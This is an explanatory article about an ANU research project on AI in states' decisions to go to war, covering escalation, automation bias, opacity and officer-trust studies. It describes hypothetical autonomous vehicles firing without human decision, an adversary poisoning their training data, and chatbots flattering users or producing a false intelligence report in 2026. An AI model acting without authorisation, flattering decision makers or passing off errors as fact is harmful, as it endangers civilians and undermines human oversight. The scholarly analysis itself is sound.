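# Anticipating the Future of War: Toni Erskine's project on AI and the decision to resort to force

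## The project, its question and the four complications

*Anticipating the Future of War: AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* is a research project on what happens when artificial intelligence (AI) informs or makes a state's decision to go to war. Toni Erskine, professor of international politics at the Australian National University (ANU), led it. Steven E. Miller, who directs the International Security Program at Harvard University's Belfer Center, ran the workshops and edited two journal issues with her. The Australian Department of Defence paid for the work, which took two and a half years and ended in 2025.

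Most writing on military AI is about its use in combat, such as weapons that pick their own targets or the software that recommended bombing targets to Israel's forces in Gaza. Erskine and Miller wanted to look at an earlier stage, when a government decides whether to begin a war or a military intervention at all. Scholars call that decision the resort to force. *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024), their introduction to the first journal issue, describes this change of subject as a move "from AI on the battlefield to AI in the war-room".

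The just war tradition separates *jus ad bellum*, the moral and legal rules on when a state may go to war, from *jus in bello*, the rules on how it may fight. International humanitarian law governs conduct within a war, while the decision to start one falls under the United Nations Charter, which forbids force between states with a few exceptions, mainly self-defence. States also hold each other to broader legal and moral expectations about when force is acceptable, which the project's writers call norms of restraint.

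In *Computer says, “war”?*, the introduction to the second issue, Erskine and Miller (2026) define AI loosely as machines' ability to imitate parts of intelligent human behaviour. They discuss only technology that already exists, not superintelligent machines. They mainly mean machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in large bodies of past data and applies them to new cases. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are one example.

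### Two routes into the decision

AI could enter a decision on war in two ways. A decision-support system gives predictions or recommendations to people, who then decide. In automated self-defence, a system selects and carries out a response to an apparent attack without a human decision at that moment.

Something close to the decision-support route caused a scare in the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that an analyst at a special operations command had used a chatbot to help prepare an intelligence report. The report identified the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East as components for a nuclear weapons programme. It circulated across the US military, and commanders planned to intercept the ship. Military planes were in the air and armed personnel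 were preparing to board when officials re-examined the report and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

The account rests on four unnamed sources, only one of whom said that the report "almost started a war". It also concerns a boarding operation that might have led to a clash with China, not a president's decision about whether to invade. But the AI's influence followed the path that concerns the project. A machine's output became a line in an analyst's report, the report became a plan, and the people involved were formally in charge at each step. Erskine and Miller call this kind of influence indirect, because the AI is used by intelligence analysts rather than by the leader, and in 2024 they had already described it as under way.

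Their simplest example of automated self-defence is a response to a cyber attack. Software might detect an intrusion into a state's networks, trace it to a foreign government and strike back at that government's systems before any official has read the first alert. If the counterstrike does enough damage, the state has resorted to force without anyone in it deciding to. Governments have a motive to automate this response because a cyber attack can do its damage before officials have time to meet.

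Specialists classify these arrangements by the person's role. With a human in the loop, no action happens unless a person initiates it. A human on the loop supervises a system that acts by itself, and can step in to abort. With the human out of the loop, the system runs unattended once someone has set it up. Decision support keeps a human in the loop by definition, which is a large part of its appeal to governments. Much of the project's work concerns how much difference the human's presence makes.

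### Workshops, publications and people

The Australian National University's *AI, Automated Systems, and Future Use-of-Force Decision Making*, the public record of the grant, lists two workshops of two days each and a one-day policy roundtable, with a closing date of 31 July 2025. The first workshop met at ANU on 29–30 June 2023 and led to a 2024 special issue of the *Australian Journal of International Affairs*, with an introduction and twelve articles. The second workshop followed on 23–24 July 2024. That month the researchers also presented their draft recommendations to nine Australian officials, five from Defence and the rest from the departments of foreign affairs, industry and home affairs.

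An abridged version of those recommendations, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, went to the UN Secretary-General in the first half of 2025. Erskine's full policy report, which has the same title, went to the Department of Defence that August. The second special issue, in *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance*, has thirteen articles and an introduction, which Cambridge University Press published online in January 2026.

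The project's public events ran during the grant and somewhat beyond it. A seminar series at the Australian National University (ANU) was still running in December 2025, when the engineer Elizabeth Williams presented ANU's *Technology and tactics* (2025), a talk on how AI adds complexity to decision-support systems. The project also featured at the British International Studies Association (BISA) conferences in 2024, 2025 and 2026. BISA's *Computer Says “War”?* (2026), the programme entry for a roundtable on 4 June 2026, describes the event as the final stage of the project.

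Erskine's policy report lists 22 researchers from institutions in seven countries. Their fields include political science, law, philosophy, psychology, engineering and mathematics. The subject more or less requires this mix. If software launched a counterstrike, lawyers would have to judge whether it broke the UN Charter, engineers would have to explain why the software fired, and psychologists would have to explain why nobody stopped it. The editors acknowledge that the contributors disagree. Some, for example, expect AI to make leaders more careful.

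A defence ministry funded the project, and its officials commented on the draft recommendations. Erskine writes that the authors alone are responsible for the final text. Most of the articles are about what could go wrong with military AI, so the ministry's funding has not made the project promotional.

### The four complications

The project's four "complications" are groups of problems expected to arise when AI enters decisions on war. Erskine and Miller proposed them for the 2023 workshop and have since sorted every article under one of them, though they concede that most articles touch on several. Contributors do not necessarily share the concern under which their article is sorted. The editors noted in 2024 that some think a supposed complication is overstated and needs no remedy.

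Complication 1 is the displacement of human judgement and its effects on deterrence and unintended escalation. Deterrence means dissuading an opponent from attacking by making it fear the consequences. It depends on predicting how the opponent will behave, and leaders do this on the assumption that the other side's decisions are made by people who deliberate, hesitate, feel fear and understand conciliatory gestures. A machine that calculates a response does none of this, and it may miss a signal that a human officer would have taken as an offer to back down. It also acts faster than people can, which leaves both sides less time to reconsider. Erskine and Miller regard automated self-defence as the most acute case, but they extend the point to advice. A leader who accepts a machine's recommendation without examining it, or without time to examine it, passes on the machine's judgement as a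 human one, and the opponent misinterprets it as a result.

Complication 2 concerns the people who use the machines. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it. Psychologists had documented it in both individuals and teams well before the current generation of AI. Over time it can lead to deskilling, the loss of human expertise through reliance on machines. When the lost skill is ethical judgement, the project uses the philosopher Shannon Vallor's term "moral deskilling". In 2024 Erskine and Miller included another effect of automation bias, which Erskine calls misplaced responsibility, the mistaken belief that a machine can bear moral responsibility for a human decision. Erskine's own article of that year describes both this risk and predicted permissibility, which comes from misreading the systems' outputs. The 2026 introduction adds the question of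 how far officers and officials trust such systems, and whether they should.

Complication 3 is algorithmic opacity, the difficulty of explaining how a machine-learning system reached its output. It matters for the legitimacy of a war because citizens and other states expect a government to justify its use of force. Erskine and Miller recall the 2003 invasion of Iraq, after which Britain held a long public inquiry into its government's reasons. If an opaque system played a dominant part in a decision to go to war, the government might be unable to explain the decision adequately to such an inquiry, or even to understand fully why it went to war. According to the 2026 text, a decision may also look less like the state's own if a private company owns the system behind it.

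Complication 4 concerns organisations. The project's wording on this point has changed since 2024, and perhaps the view behind it has too. In 2024 Erskine and Miller wrote of "the likelihood that AI-enabled systems would exacerbate organisational decision-making pathologies". In the study of bureaucracies, pathologies are the habits by which an institution defeats its own purposes. In this version, AI worsens those habits, distorting strategic decisions and disrupting chains of command. The 2025 submission to the UN took the same position. In a policy report that August, Erskine described AI as affecting organisational structures and chains of command, "whether degrading or enhancing" the way decisions are made. The 2026 introduction also allows for both outcomes, mentions pathologies only as one possible effect, and adds the changes that institutions might make to protect themselves.

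The new wording is easier to defend but less informative, because a claim that AI will either degrade or enhance a ministry could hardly turn out false, as a claim that AI will worsen its bad habits could. The revision does draw a clearer boundary with automation bias, the subject of Complication 2, which involves a person and a machine. Complication 4 is about a whole organisation and its machines, which can go wrong even if each official is alert.

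### Is the change inevitable?

All of this matters in practice only if governments are likely to use AI in decisions to resort to force, and Erskine and Miller think they will. In 2024 they called the development inevitable, and in 2026 they wrote that more direct contributions by existing systems were "imminent and inevitable". Yet they concede in the 2026 article that the proposal "remains speculative". The two statements are compatible only if "inevitable" is read as a confident forecast. That forecast has three supports, which are not equally strong.

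AI already informs other kinds of decision. Courts use it to judge the likelihood of reoffending, hospitals to diagnose and insurers to price, and the editors see no reason why war should stay exempt. They can also point to trials in which the consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with US special forces tested systems for predicting an adversary's attacks. These examples are persuasive evidence that institutions will adopt AI for decisions about war, but weaker evidence that it will be useful. A hospital has thousands of past cases from which a system can learn and against which someone can check it, while decisions to begin a war are few and unlike one another. Governments may still adopt a tool that does not work very well. The Chinese ship affair suggests how, because an analyst could use a chatbot to help assess the cargo without any government having to decide that one should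 be used.

Rivalry is another support. If a state believes that its opponents decide faster or see further with AI, it will want the same.

The 2026 introduction adds a commercial argument. In late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all made agreements, through defence industry partners, to provide their models to US national security agencies. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, while keeping its ban on weapons development. In February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Meta's published terms for its Llama models still forbade military use even as its partners sold a military version. Erskine and Miller conclude that AI-informed deliberation about war has become part of the industry's business model. As the editors acknowledge in a note, though, these companies are mostly selling help with analysis and planning. They add that once such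 tools are built into command systems, the step to automated escalation becomes technically feasible. That is a reason for concern about delegation, but automated escalation is still far from inevitable.

The same article provides the best evidence against a blanket claim. Erskine and Miller find "very little inclination anywhere" to hand over the decision to use nuclear weapons, even though rivalry ought to push hardest towards automation where minutes count, and they count most in a nuclear exchange. An automatic launch system could also, in principle, strengthen deterrence by making retaliation more certain. But the United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear use, and has repeated the promise since. France, Britain and the United States jointly pledged human control that year at the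 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the principle in November 2024, two months after a summit in Seoul produced a non-binding document to the same effect, with the support of 61 states.

These promises call for some caution. In 2024 Erskine and Miller mentioned reports that Russia still keeps a Soviet "dead hand" system for launching a retaliatory strike. The nuclear powers have also shown little willingness to let others hold them to their word. In 2025 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, voted on a draft resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations record shows 118 states in favour, 44 abstaining and nine against, among them the United States, Russia, France and Britain. The full Assembly passed it on 1 December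 by the same margin, as resolution 80/23. *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that no nuclear weapons state supported it. A vote against the resolution need not mean that a government has changed its mind about human control, since it may dislike other clauses or resent the Assembly's involvement, but the pledges remain voluntary.

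The pledges also cover less than they seem to, because they require a human to initiate the launch but don't address the information that person relies on. A president could keep every promise about human control and still do little more than endorse a computer's conclusion. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports a warning from experts, including former military officials, that false or corrupted data could distort nuclear decision-making and lead to a hasty launch. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike, relying on information from 18 intelligence organisations. Erskine and Miller expect several of these to run their own AI systems, whose assessments may conflict.

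So "inevitable" describes AI advice far better than it describes delegation to AI. AI already informs decisions on force through intelligence work, companies are selling more of it, and the nuclear pledges do not rule out AI advice. States have refused, at least in public, to delegate nuclear launch decisions to AI, but they have made no comparable refusal for cyber defence or for encounters between unmanned submarines. The editors observe that limits on AI in the resort to force have rarely been part of negotiations.

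## The case that AI will make wrongful or accidental war more likely

The project's more cautious contributors describe three ways in which AI could lead to accidental or unjustified wars. Machines could start a conflict that neither side intended, machine advice could make leaders too ready to use force, and governments that come to depend on that advice could lose the ability to learn from their own wars. Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams, engineers at the Australian National University, write that to their knowledge no state yet uses AI decision support directly in decisions to resort to force, though it plays an indirect role through intelligence work. The contributors therefore argue largely from hypothetical cases and from what happens when people work with automated systems in other fields.

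### Escalation

Deterrence depends both on the opponent's fear and on the threatening side's willingness to hold back, since otherwise the opponent gains nothing by giving way. During a crisis the two sides communicate largely through actions, such as turning a ship around or firing a shot across another ship's bow. These signals are ambiguous, and they prevent a war only if someone on the other side works out what they mean.

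Automated self-defence takes that person out of the exchange. In *Delegating war initiation to machines*, the lawyer Ashley Deeks (2024) notes that governments may come to see autonomy as necessary against hypersonic missiles and other very fast attacks. She argues that using such a system may amount to handing a machine the decision to start a war.

Deeks, who teaches at the University of Virginia, has since described three ways in which this could go wrong. In each, a country called State A operates armed underwater vehicles that can fire without a human decision. In one case, two of State B's warships pass peacefully through State A's territorial waters, as the law of the sea allows, and a flaw in the system leads the vehicles to classify them as an imminent threat and sink them. The cause might be poor training data, weak testing or an overly sensitive design, and the designers might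 never find out which.

In another case, State B secretly poisons the data on which State A trains its vehicles, hoping to make them misidentify threats. The vehicles classify a cruise ship with 1,000 passengers, registered in neighbouring State C, as a naval vessel about to attack. They fire missiles at the ship and at a naval operations centre in State C's territory. State B, without using force itself, has caused State A to attack a country with which State A had no quarrel.

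In the last case, unmanned vehicles clash without any malfunction or sabotage. State A's vehicles detect State B's unmanned vehicles just outside its territorial waters and move closer, using active sonar to collect information about them. State B's designers trained their vehicles to jam any hostile sonar. State A's designers trained theirs to treat jamming as hostile and to fire warning shots near its source. State B's vehicles return fire at anything that shoots in their direction, so they sink State A's vehicles. A human crew might have understood that a shot aimed to miss was a demand to stop, but State B's vehicles did not distinguish warning shots from attacks.

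The claim about signals has a little experimental support. The two Australian National University engineers cite a 2020 wargame by Wong and colleagues, in which AI-enabled systems were poor at understanding human signals of deterrence, making escalation more likely. That is a single study of older technology, and the difficulty need not be permanent, since designers who expected warning shots could train a vehicle to recognise them. Deeks's last case depends on designers failing to foresee the encounter, which is plausible for rival navies that build in secret and cannot test their systems against each other.

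None of these accidents is yet a war, and people in each capital would still decide what to do next. After an American warship mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, the two countries did not go to war. In her brief for Erskine's policy report, Deeks suggests that adversaries may forgive human error more readily than machine error. If so, a government whose machines fired by mistake would have trouble calming the victim. In the poisoned case, State A would have to contact State C at once and perhaps share forensic data from its vehicles, which a navy would be reluctant to do.

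It is unclear whether State A has broken the law, because the UN Charter does not say what happens when a state sincerely but wrongly thinks it is under attack. Article 51 permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a strict reading, a mistaken state is always in the wrong, however careful it was. Deeks tentatively prefers a more lenient test, which draws on the work of another international lawyer, Marko Milanovic. Under this test, a state might escape responsibility if its mistake was honest and also objectively reasonable, meaning that a careful state with the same information could have made it too. State practice offers some support for this view. After the 1988 shooting, the United States suggested that a mistake of fact might not make it legally responsible, and several other governments, including those of Britain, France and Brazil, seemed to agree.

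A machine has no honest beliefs, so for an automated system the test depends on how carefully the state trained, tested and secured it. Deeks would require State A to prove that it had taken care. If it did so in the flawed case, it might escape responsibility, though it might still owe compensation. In the poisoned case, if State B corrupted the data before State A's tests, State A is probably responsible, provided that reasonable security and testing would have prevented or revealed the tampering. If State B got in after the tests, despite reasonable security, State A might plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control. State B's responsibility is greater if it could foresee that the vehicles would fire. In the last case Deeks blames both states, because unmanned vehicles are now common enough that each should have foreseen such an encounter.

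The lenient test is hard to apply here because Milanovic has in mind on-the-spot reactions with no time to deliberate, and a government that sends armed vehicles on an indefinite patrol has had plenty. The law's vagueness also adds to the danger. Deeks expects that if states agreed in advance on who is responsible for a machine's error, victims would respond more predictably and accidents would be less likely to grow into wars.

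Nuclear-armed states must also worry that a rival will strike first. A state can wait in a crisis if it trusts its second-strike capability, the weapons that would survive an attack and allow it to retaliate. If it doubts that they would survive, it has a reason to use them early. Benjamin Zala (2023), in *Should AI Stay or Should AI Go?*, considers the risks of AI alongside the growing importance of non-nuclear weapons with strategic effects, such as precision missiles, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons. These make nuclear deterrence more fragile because one side could use them to disable the other's nuclear forces or weaken its retaliation.

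In his brief for the policy report, Zala distinguishes two ways AI adds to this pressure. One is automated deployment, where no person decides to use a nuclear weapon or one of these non-nuclear ones. An opponent would have to fear an attack that no leader had ordered or could be talked out of, and might prefer to move first. The other is early warning, where people still decide but AI helps them judge whether an attack is coming. A convincing false alarm could persuade them that they must launch at once or lose their weapons. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed a computer warning of incoming American missiles as a malfunction. It is not known whether an officer would doubt a modern system as readily.

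For nuclear weapons, the danger is more likely to come from AI in early warning than from machines launching the weapons, given the nuclear powers' pledges on human control. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* similarly argues that governments are unlikely to let machines launch nuclear weapons, but that miscalculation and machine speed could make people more likely to go to war. Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confident a nuclear state is in its second-strike forces, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation. If he is right, the risk is greatest for states whose forces are small or exposed, and AI need not raise it everywhere. Zala himself accepts that AI could help stabilise some relationships between nuclear states.

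### The effect on leaders

A decision-support system leaves a person in charge, at least formally, but Erskine thinks it could still weaken restraint. Her 2024 BISA conference paper, *Before Algorithmic Armageddon*, presents this as a danger of existing systems that has been obscured by fears about future superintelligence. She divides the danger into misplaced responsibility and predicted permissibility.

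Misplaced responsibility begins when a leader sees the AI system as an agent that weighs options and judges between them. The leader may then feel that the system made the decision, or at least shared in it, and so shares the blame if the war is a bad one. But the system cannot take on this responsibility, because nobody can punish or shame it and it cannot reflect on what it has done. The duty to avoid an unjust war remains with the leader, who now feels it less strongly.

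Erskine and Miller think chatbots strengthen this illusion, because their fluency leads users to credit them with understanding and a concern for truth. The two editors describe these programs as only predicting which symbol is likely to come next. Many researchers would dispute that description of the newest models. But the argument about responsibility does not depend on it, because a system could be right far more often than any general and still be unable to answer for a war before a parliament or a court.

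The evidence for misplaced responsibility comes mainly from people who operate machines. The engineer Mary Cummings has warned that automated interfaces can create a "moral buffer", which lets people distance themselves from their own actions. Erskine's example is the Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret that can find, track and shoot targets by itself. As a safeguard, its makers required a person to enter a password and authorise the shot, but this achieves little if the operator accepts whatever target the machine has selected. Heads of government, by contrast, often have days or weeks to decide, advisers who disagree, and voters who will blame them whatever a computer recommended. The idea that leaders would feel as detached as a turret operator is a guess. Horowitz also suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people gain experience with AI.

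Predicted permissibility arises when leaders consider whether a war would be justified. Under the just war tradition, a government must have a just cause, war must be the last resort, the harm must be proportionate to the good, and there must be a reasonable chance of success. Whether a war would meet these conditions is a judgement about an uncertain future, and sensible people disagree. An AI system that returns a single number can make the answer look settled.

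A hypothetical example shows how this could lead to war. A government's system monitors military exercises on a neighbour's side of the border. It flags 90 per cent of the exercises that lead to an attack and 5 per cent of those that do not. When it flags an exercise, an official tells the cabinet that a system with a 90 per cent success rate predicts an invasion. Ministers conclude that an attack is imminent and that they are entitled to strike first.

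The ministers have misread the number. Suppose that only one exercise in a hundred leads to an attack. Out of 1,000 exercises, the system will flag nine of the ten that are real threats and about 50 of the 990 that are harmless, so a flagged exercise has only about a 15 per cent chance of ending in an attack. Even if the chance were 90 per cent, the ministers would be wrong to use that estimate to settle the moral and legal question of whether to strike. They would still have to judge whether an offer of talks would prevent the attack, and whether the deaths from their own strike would be proportionate.

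Erskine's argument is less convincing about which way the error will push decisions. Misplaced faith in a prediction could also keep a country out of a war, if the system rated an attack unlikely. She needs a reason to think false certainty will favour force more often than restraint. In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Neil Renic (2026) offers action bias, the irrational preference for doing something over doing nothing, as one such reason. For instance, goalkeepers facing a penalty tend to leap when they could stay where they are. Renic fears that working closely with AI will get decision makers used to acting. He cites a report that Israeli personnel normally spent only 20 seconds on each target marked by the Lavender system before authorising the bombing, just to make sure the target was male. He admits that the parallel is imperfect, and those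 personnel were choosing targets in a war that had already begun.

Renic argues more broadly that political wisdom requires a "tragic sensibility", a recognition that foresight is limited, that uncertainty is permanent and that unconstrained ambition is dangerous. He thinks that AI's appeal is misleading for the two just war principles it seems best suited to, which both sound like forecasts: whether a war has a reasonable prospect of success, and whether a limited strike would escalate. A system can process figures on equipment, money and natural resources, but nobody can give it reliable figures for morale, will or luck. Past wars are also a poor guide to the next one because success means different things in different wars. For Ukraine it might mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land that Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state.

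Worse, in his view, leaders who have such forecasts may stop asking what a war is for. American officials in Vietnam relied on body counts and other statistics, and underestimated how long their opponents would go on fighting. In Libya in 2011, a good enough system would surely have predicted NATO's quick military victory, but leaders would have learned nothing from that forecast about the country's political collapse afterwards.

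Both examples also count against Renic's argument, because the officials made these mistakes without AI. He concedes that people have a dismal record of overestimating their chances in war, and that fear and revenge have driven states into reckless wars. Other contributors, such as Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler, hope that AI could help with these problems. The Vietnam War shows that leaders who trust numbers can lose sight of politics, but it doesn't show that better numbers would make their judgement worse. Renic also has no direct evidence that AI advice has dulled leaders' judgement.

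### The effect on the state

Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis, of Vanderbilt University, extend the argument from leaders to the institutions around them. They expect AI to become part of a government's ordinary procedures. Officers, legislators and ministers would all use it and build on one another's results. They call this condition "Borgs in the org". The phrase comes from earlier writing on organisations and alludes to the part-machine species in *Star Trek*.

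They are concerned with institutional learning, which they define as a state examining the consequences of its past actions and then changing its rules, procedures or culture in ways that outlast the people involved. Their example is the British inquiry into the Iraq war, which reported in 2016 that the government had gone to war before exhausting the peaceful alternatives and that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat. Officials then reviewed how the government makes national security decisions, including how advice reaches ministers and how to adjust a strategy when things go wrong.

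Erskine and Davis foresee four changes that would make such learning harder. AI would disrupt the existing structure of deliberation, information would reach ministers by new routes that bypass the chain of command, and it would be less clear who was accountable for what. They accept that this might be temporary, since a government could draw up new lines of responsibility. Even then, parts of the decision would remain hidden inside opaque algorithms, so a later inquiry might not know what to correct.

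Automation bias could also become an institutional habit. A ministry might shorten the time for checking certain kinds of predictions, and later drop the check as redundant. Even a sceptical official would then have no procedure for questioning them. Organisations already resist change, and AI would magnify this tendency. Systems that learn from past data analyse new situations using patterns from old ones, so officials who rely on them might never consider an option without a precedent.

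Erskine and Davis call the combined result institutional atrophy. It affects how states respond when other countries condemn them for an unlawful war. A government can learn from such criticism only if it is able to examine what it did and reform itself. Officials in a state that has lost this ability may still sincerely profess the norms of restraint, but condemnation will have less effect on the state's decisions. If many states decline in this way, the shared understanding that gives the norms their force could also decay.

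This is the most speculative of the cautious arguments, and Erskine and Davis present it as a preliminary framework for others to test. They draw on established research into opacity and automation bias, but applying automation bias to a whole state is their own extension. AI could also have some of the opposite effects. If a government kept its system and data, investigators could rerun the system with different inputs, which they cannot do with a minister's memory. A system that reproduces past practice might help preserve old norms of restraint as well as obstruct new ones.

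The final step, from less learning to less restraint, is the hardest to establish. Erskine and Davis claim only that institutional learning is necessary for a state to internalise these norms, not that it is sufficient, since a state may examine its conduct and decide to defend it. States also refrain from war because they fear defeat, sanctions or the loss of allies, and a state that learns nothing from its past wars may still fear these. The effect would also be slow to appear. The British inquiry reported thirteen years after the invasion of Iraq, so a state could lose much of its capacity to learn before its decisions on war visibly changed.

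## The case that AI can improve the decision, and the evidence between the two sides

Renic concedes that leaders made terrible decisions about war long before they had AI, and the hopeful contributors start from there. Leaders misread their opponents, settled on a plan too early and worked through crises without sleep. Marcus Holmes, Nicholas Wheeler and Karina Vold think AI could help with some of these faults, though none of them wants it to make the decision.

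### How AI could help

Holmes, of William & Mary in Virginia, and Wheeler, of the University of Birmingham, focus on "security dilemma sensibility" in nuclear crises. A security dilemma arises when one state arms to protect itself and another mistakes this for preparation to attack. The second state then arms too, which seems to confirm the first one's fears. Leaders show security dilemma sensibility when they recognise that an opponent's threatening behaviour may come from fear, and that their own actions may have caused that fear. Most people find this hard when they are frightened and angry.

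Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, a press summary of Holmes and Wheeler's article, uses the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as an example. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent President Kennedy a long, emotional private letter suggesting that he would remove the missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The next day, a colder public message added a demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers had to work out whether Khrushchev had hardened his position, given way to his colleagues or become more frightened. An AI system, which would not have been angry or concerned for its reputation, might have set out these explanations with the evidence for each if it had access to his earlier letters and to reports on Soviet forces.

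Holmes and Wheeler think this detachment would help leaders interpret an opponent's motives, but it is also one of their reasons for keeping people in charge. AI cannot feel fear or trust, and these emotions influence what leaders do. Holmes and Wheeler therefore want AI to complement human judgement and reject giving it control of nuclear weapons.

Their proposal needs an adviser that will tell a president unwelcome things, and current chatbots may be badly suited to this. Defense One (2026) describes a Princeton paper which found that chatbots' flattery gives users false confidence and confines them to the beliefs they already hold. A president who was sure an opponent was bluffing might get back a better-argued version of the same belief. Designers could build a system that disagrees, but the president would still have to want one.

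Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, looks at the senior officers who advise governments on their military options. A study based on 30 interviews with NATO commanders and staff officers concluded that they rely on professional judgement, discretion and intuition. Some psychologists distrust intuition because it uses mental shortcuts that lead to predictable errors. Vold thinks commanders need it when time is short, and she proposes using AI to improve it.

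AI could help by narrowing the options. According to a 2023 US Army handbook, a commander with very little time can have the staff develop a single plan, often chosen by intuition. AI could first compare many possible plans, using data on terrain, weather, the two sides' forces and nearby civilians, and give the commander a ranked list. It could also support mental models, the simplified pictures people have of a situation, by drawing diagrams or predicting how different manoeuvres would turn out. Finally, AI could help detect exhaustion. The advisers who met in the White House Situation Room on 12 September 2001 had puffy eyes from lack of sleep. A device that tracks sleep, heart rate and hours on duty could warn such people that they are too tired to decide well.

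Vold describes her argument as playing devil's advocate and leaves readers to weigh the benefits against the risks. The fatigue monitor seems the safest of her ideas because it only has to recognise a tired person, not predict a war. The ranked list is more troubling because armies have good data on hills and weather but much less on what an enemy government intends. A list of military plans may also leave out diplomacy, so it could help a government choose how to attack without helping it decide whether to attack.

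Osonde Osoba, another contributor, questions the assumption that deskilling is always a loss. It can accompany useful specialisation, since people who hand over one task have more time to become good at another. Analysts might forget how to count tanks in satellite photographs but have more time to work out why the tanks are there. Whether this is a good exchange depends on which skill they lose. A ministry can do without the counting if it has another way to check the machine's count, but it must keep the ability to judge whether a threat justifies a war so that it can question the machine's advice.

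AI might also give leaders more time to decide. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that if AI in early warning and surveillance could do this, it could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation. Zala worries about the same use of AI because it could produce a convincing false alarm. Both effects are possible, and a government would need to know how many minutes the system gains and how often it is wrong. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how crises escalate, but even he thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

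### Will people keep their own judgement?

These proposals all assume that the person who receives the advice will keep thinking. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran the project's experiment on this subject, reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). In October 2023, he surveyed officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges. Most were between 36 and 55, and future generals and admirals will come from this group.

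The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which people see a series of invented cases with several features varied at random, so the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. Lushenko asked the officers to imagine a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an equally strong opponent. Each officer rated nine versions of the technology, from strong distrust to strong trust. The versions differed in nine respects, including the system's precision, the number of civilian deaths and which other countries used it. The table gives some of the average effects on trust, which Lushenko put on a scale from 0 to 1.

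| Change in the technology described | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Fewest civilian deaths to most | −0.31 |
| Shared human and machine control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| Moderate precision to maximum precision | +0.11 |
| No regulation to international regulation | +0.09 |
| Strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| Medium contribution to the mission to high | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths had a large effect, more than one point on the officers' five-point scale. Whether China, Russia or an ally had also adopted the technology made no clear difference. That counts slightly against the view that rivalry will push AI into decisions on war, though officers may have to use a system whether they trust it or not.

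Lushenko concludes that officers remain sceptical and do not defer to machines uncritically. Their answers do show that they trust some systems more than others. But average trust was about 0.65 for many of the features, above the midpoint of the scale, and even fully autonomous systems scored 0.59. Only the highest level of civilian deaths brought trust below the midpoint, to 0.47.

The survey also does not measure over-reliance. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, whereas over-reliance means accepting an output that is wrong. A researcher can detect over-reliance only by giving people advice, some of it false, and seeing who follows it. These officers read descriptions of systems but received no advice from them. Their ratings in a classroom may not match how readily they would accept a system's assessment in a crisis. Lushenko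 acknowledges that trust may amount to over-reliance, and that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lost sleep of a crisis. The hypothetical war had also already begun, so the officers were not deciding whether to start one.

A more realistic test gives the hopeful side some support. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a close replica of a decision-support system for military targeting. It found strong evidence that people were averse to the algorithm's advice, especially when many bystanders might die. This is the opposite of automation bias, which the researchers expected many readers to fear. When the system explained its recommendations, people became less averse to them and evaluated them more thoughtfully. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reproduced the study's conclusions.

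Research outside the military suggests the opposite. Defense One also reports that Wharton researchers found people spending less and less time checking language models' answers, and relying on them even when they knew the answers were wrong, a pattern the researchers call "cognitive surrender". The two findings may be compatible, because people seem to grow wary when a machine proposes something visibly lethal, but much less so when it helps them with a document. If so, the weak point is likely to come early in the process, in office work that doesn't feel like a decision about force.

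The false intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 fits this pattern. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which recounts CNN's story, the analyst gave the chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like any other intelligence product.

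CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. One source called the report "entirely false", and officials learned only shortly before the operation that AI had helped to produce it. The Pentagon did not comment. Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that CNN did not explain exactly how officials found the error. Three senior Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter refers to a "potential AI-hallucination", according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

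The incident supports both sides. People caught the mistake before anyone boarded the ship, as a human in the loop is meant to do. But they caught it very late, after the report had passed through an organisation that, according to Schuler, has no single standard for verifying AI output.

The planned boarding is weaker evidence about how leaders decide on war, since they usually have more time and more advisers than the officers who planned it. If the boarding had gone ahead, Washington and Beijing would each have had further chances to avoid fighting. The incident is more relevant to accidental war, because a violent boarding could have put two nuclear-armed governments in a crisis that neither had chosen.

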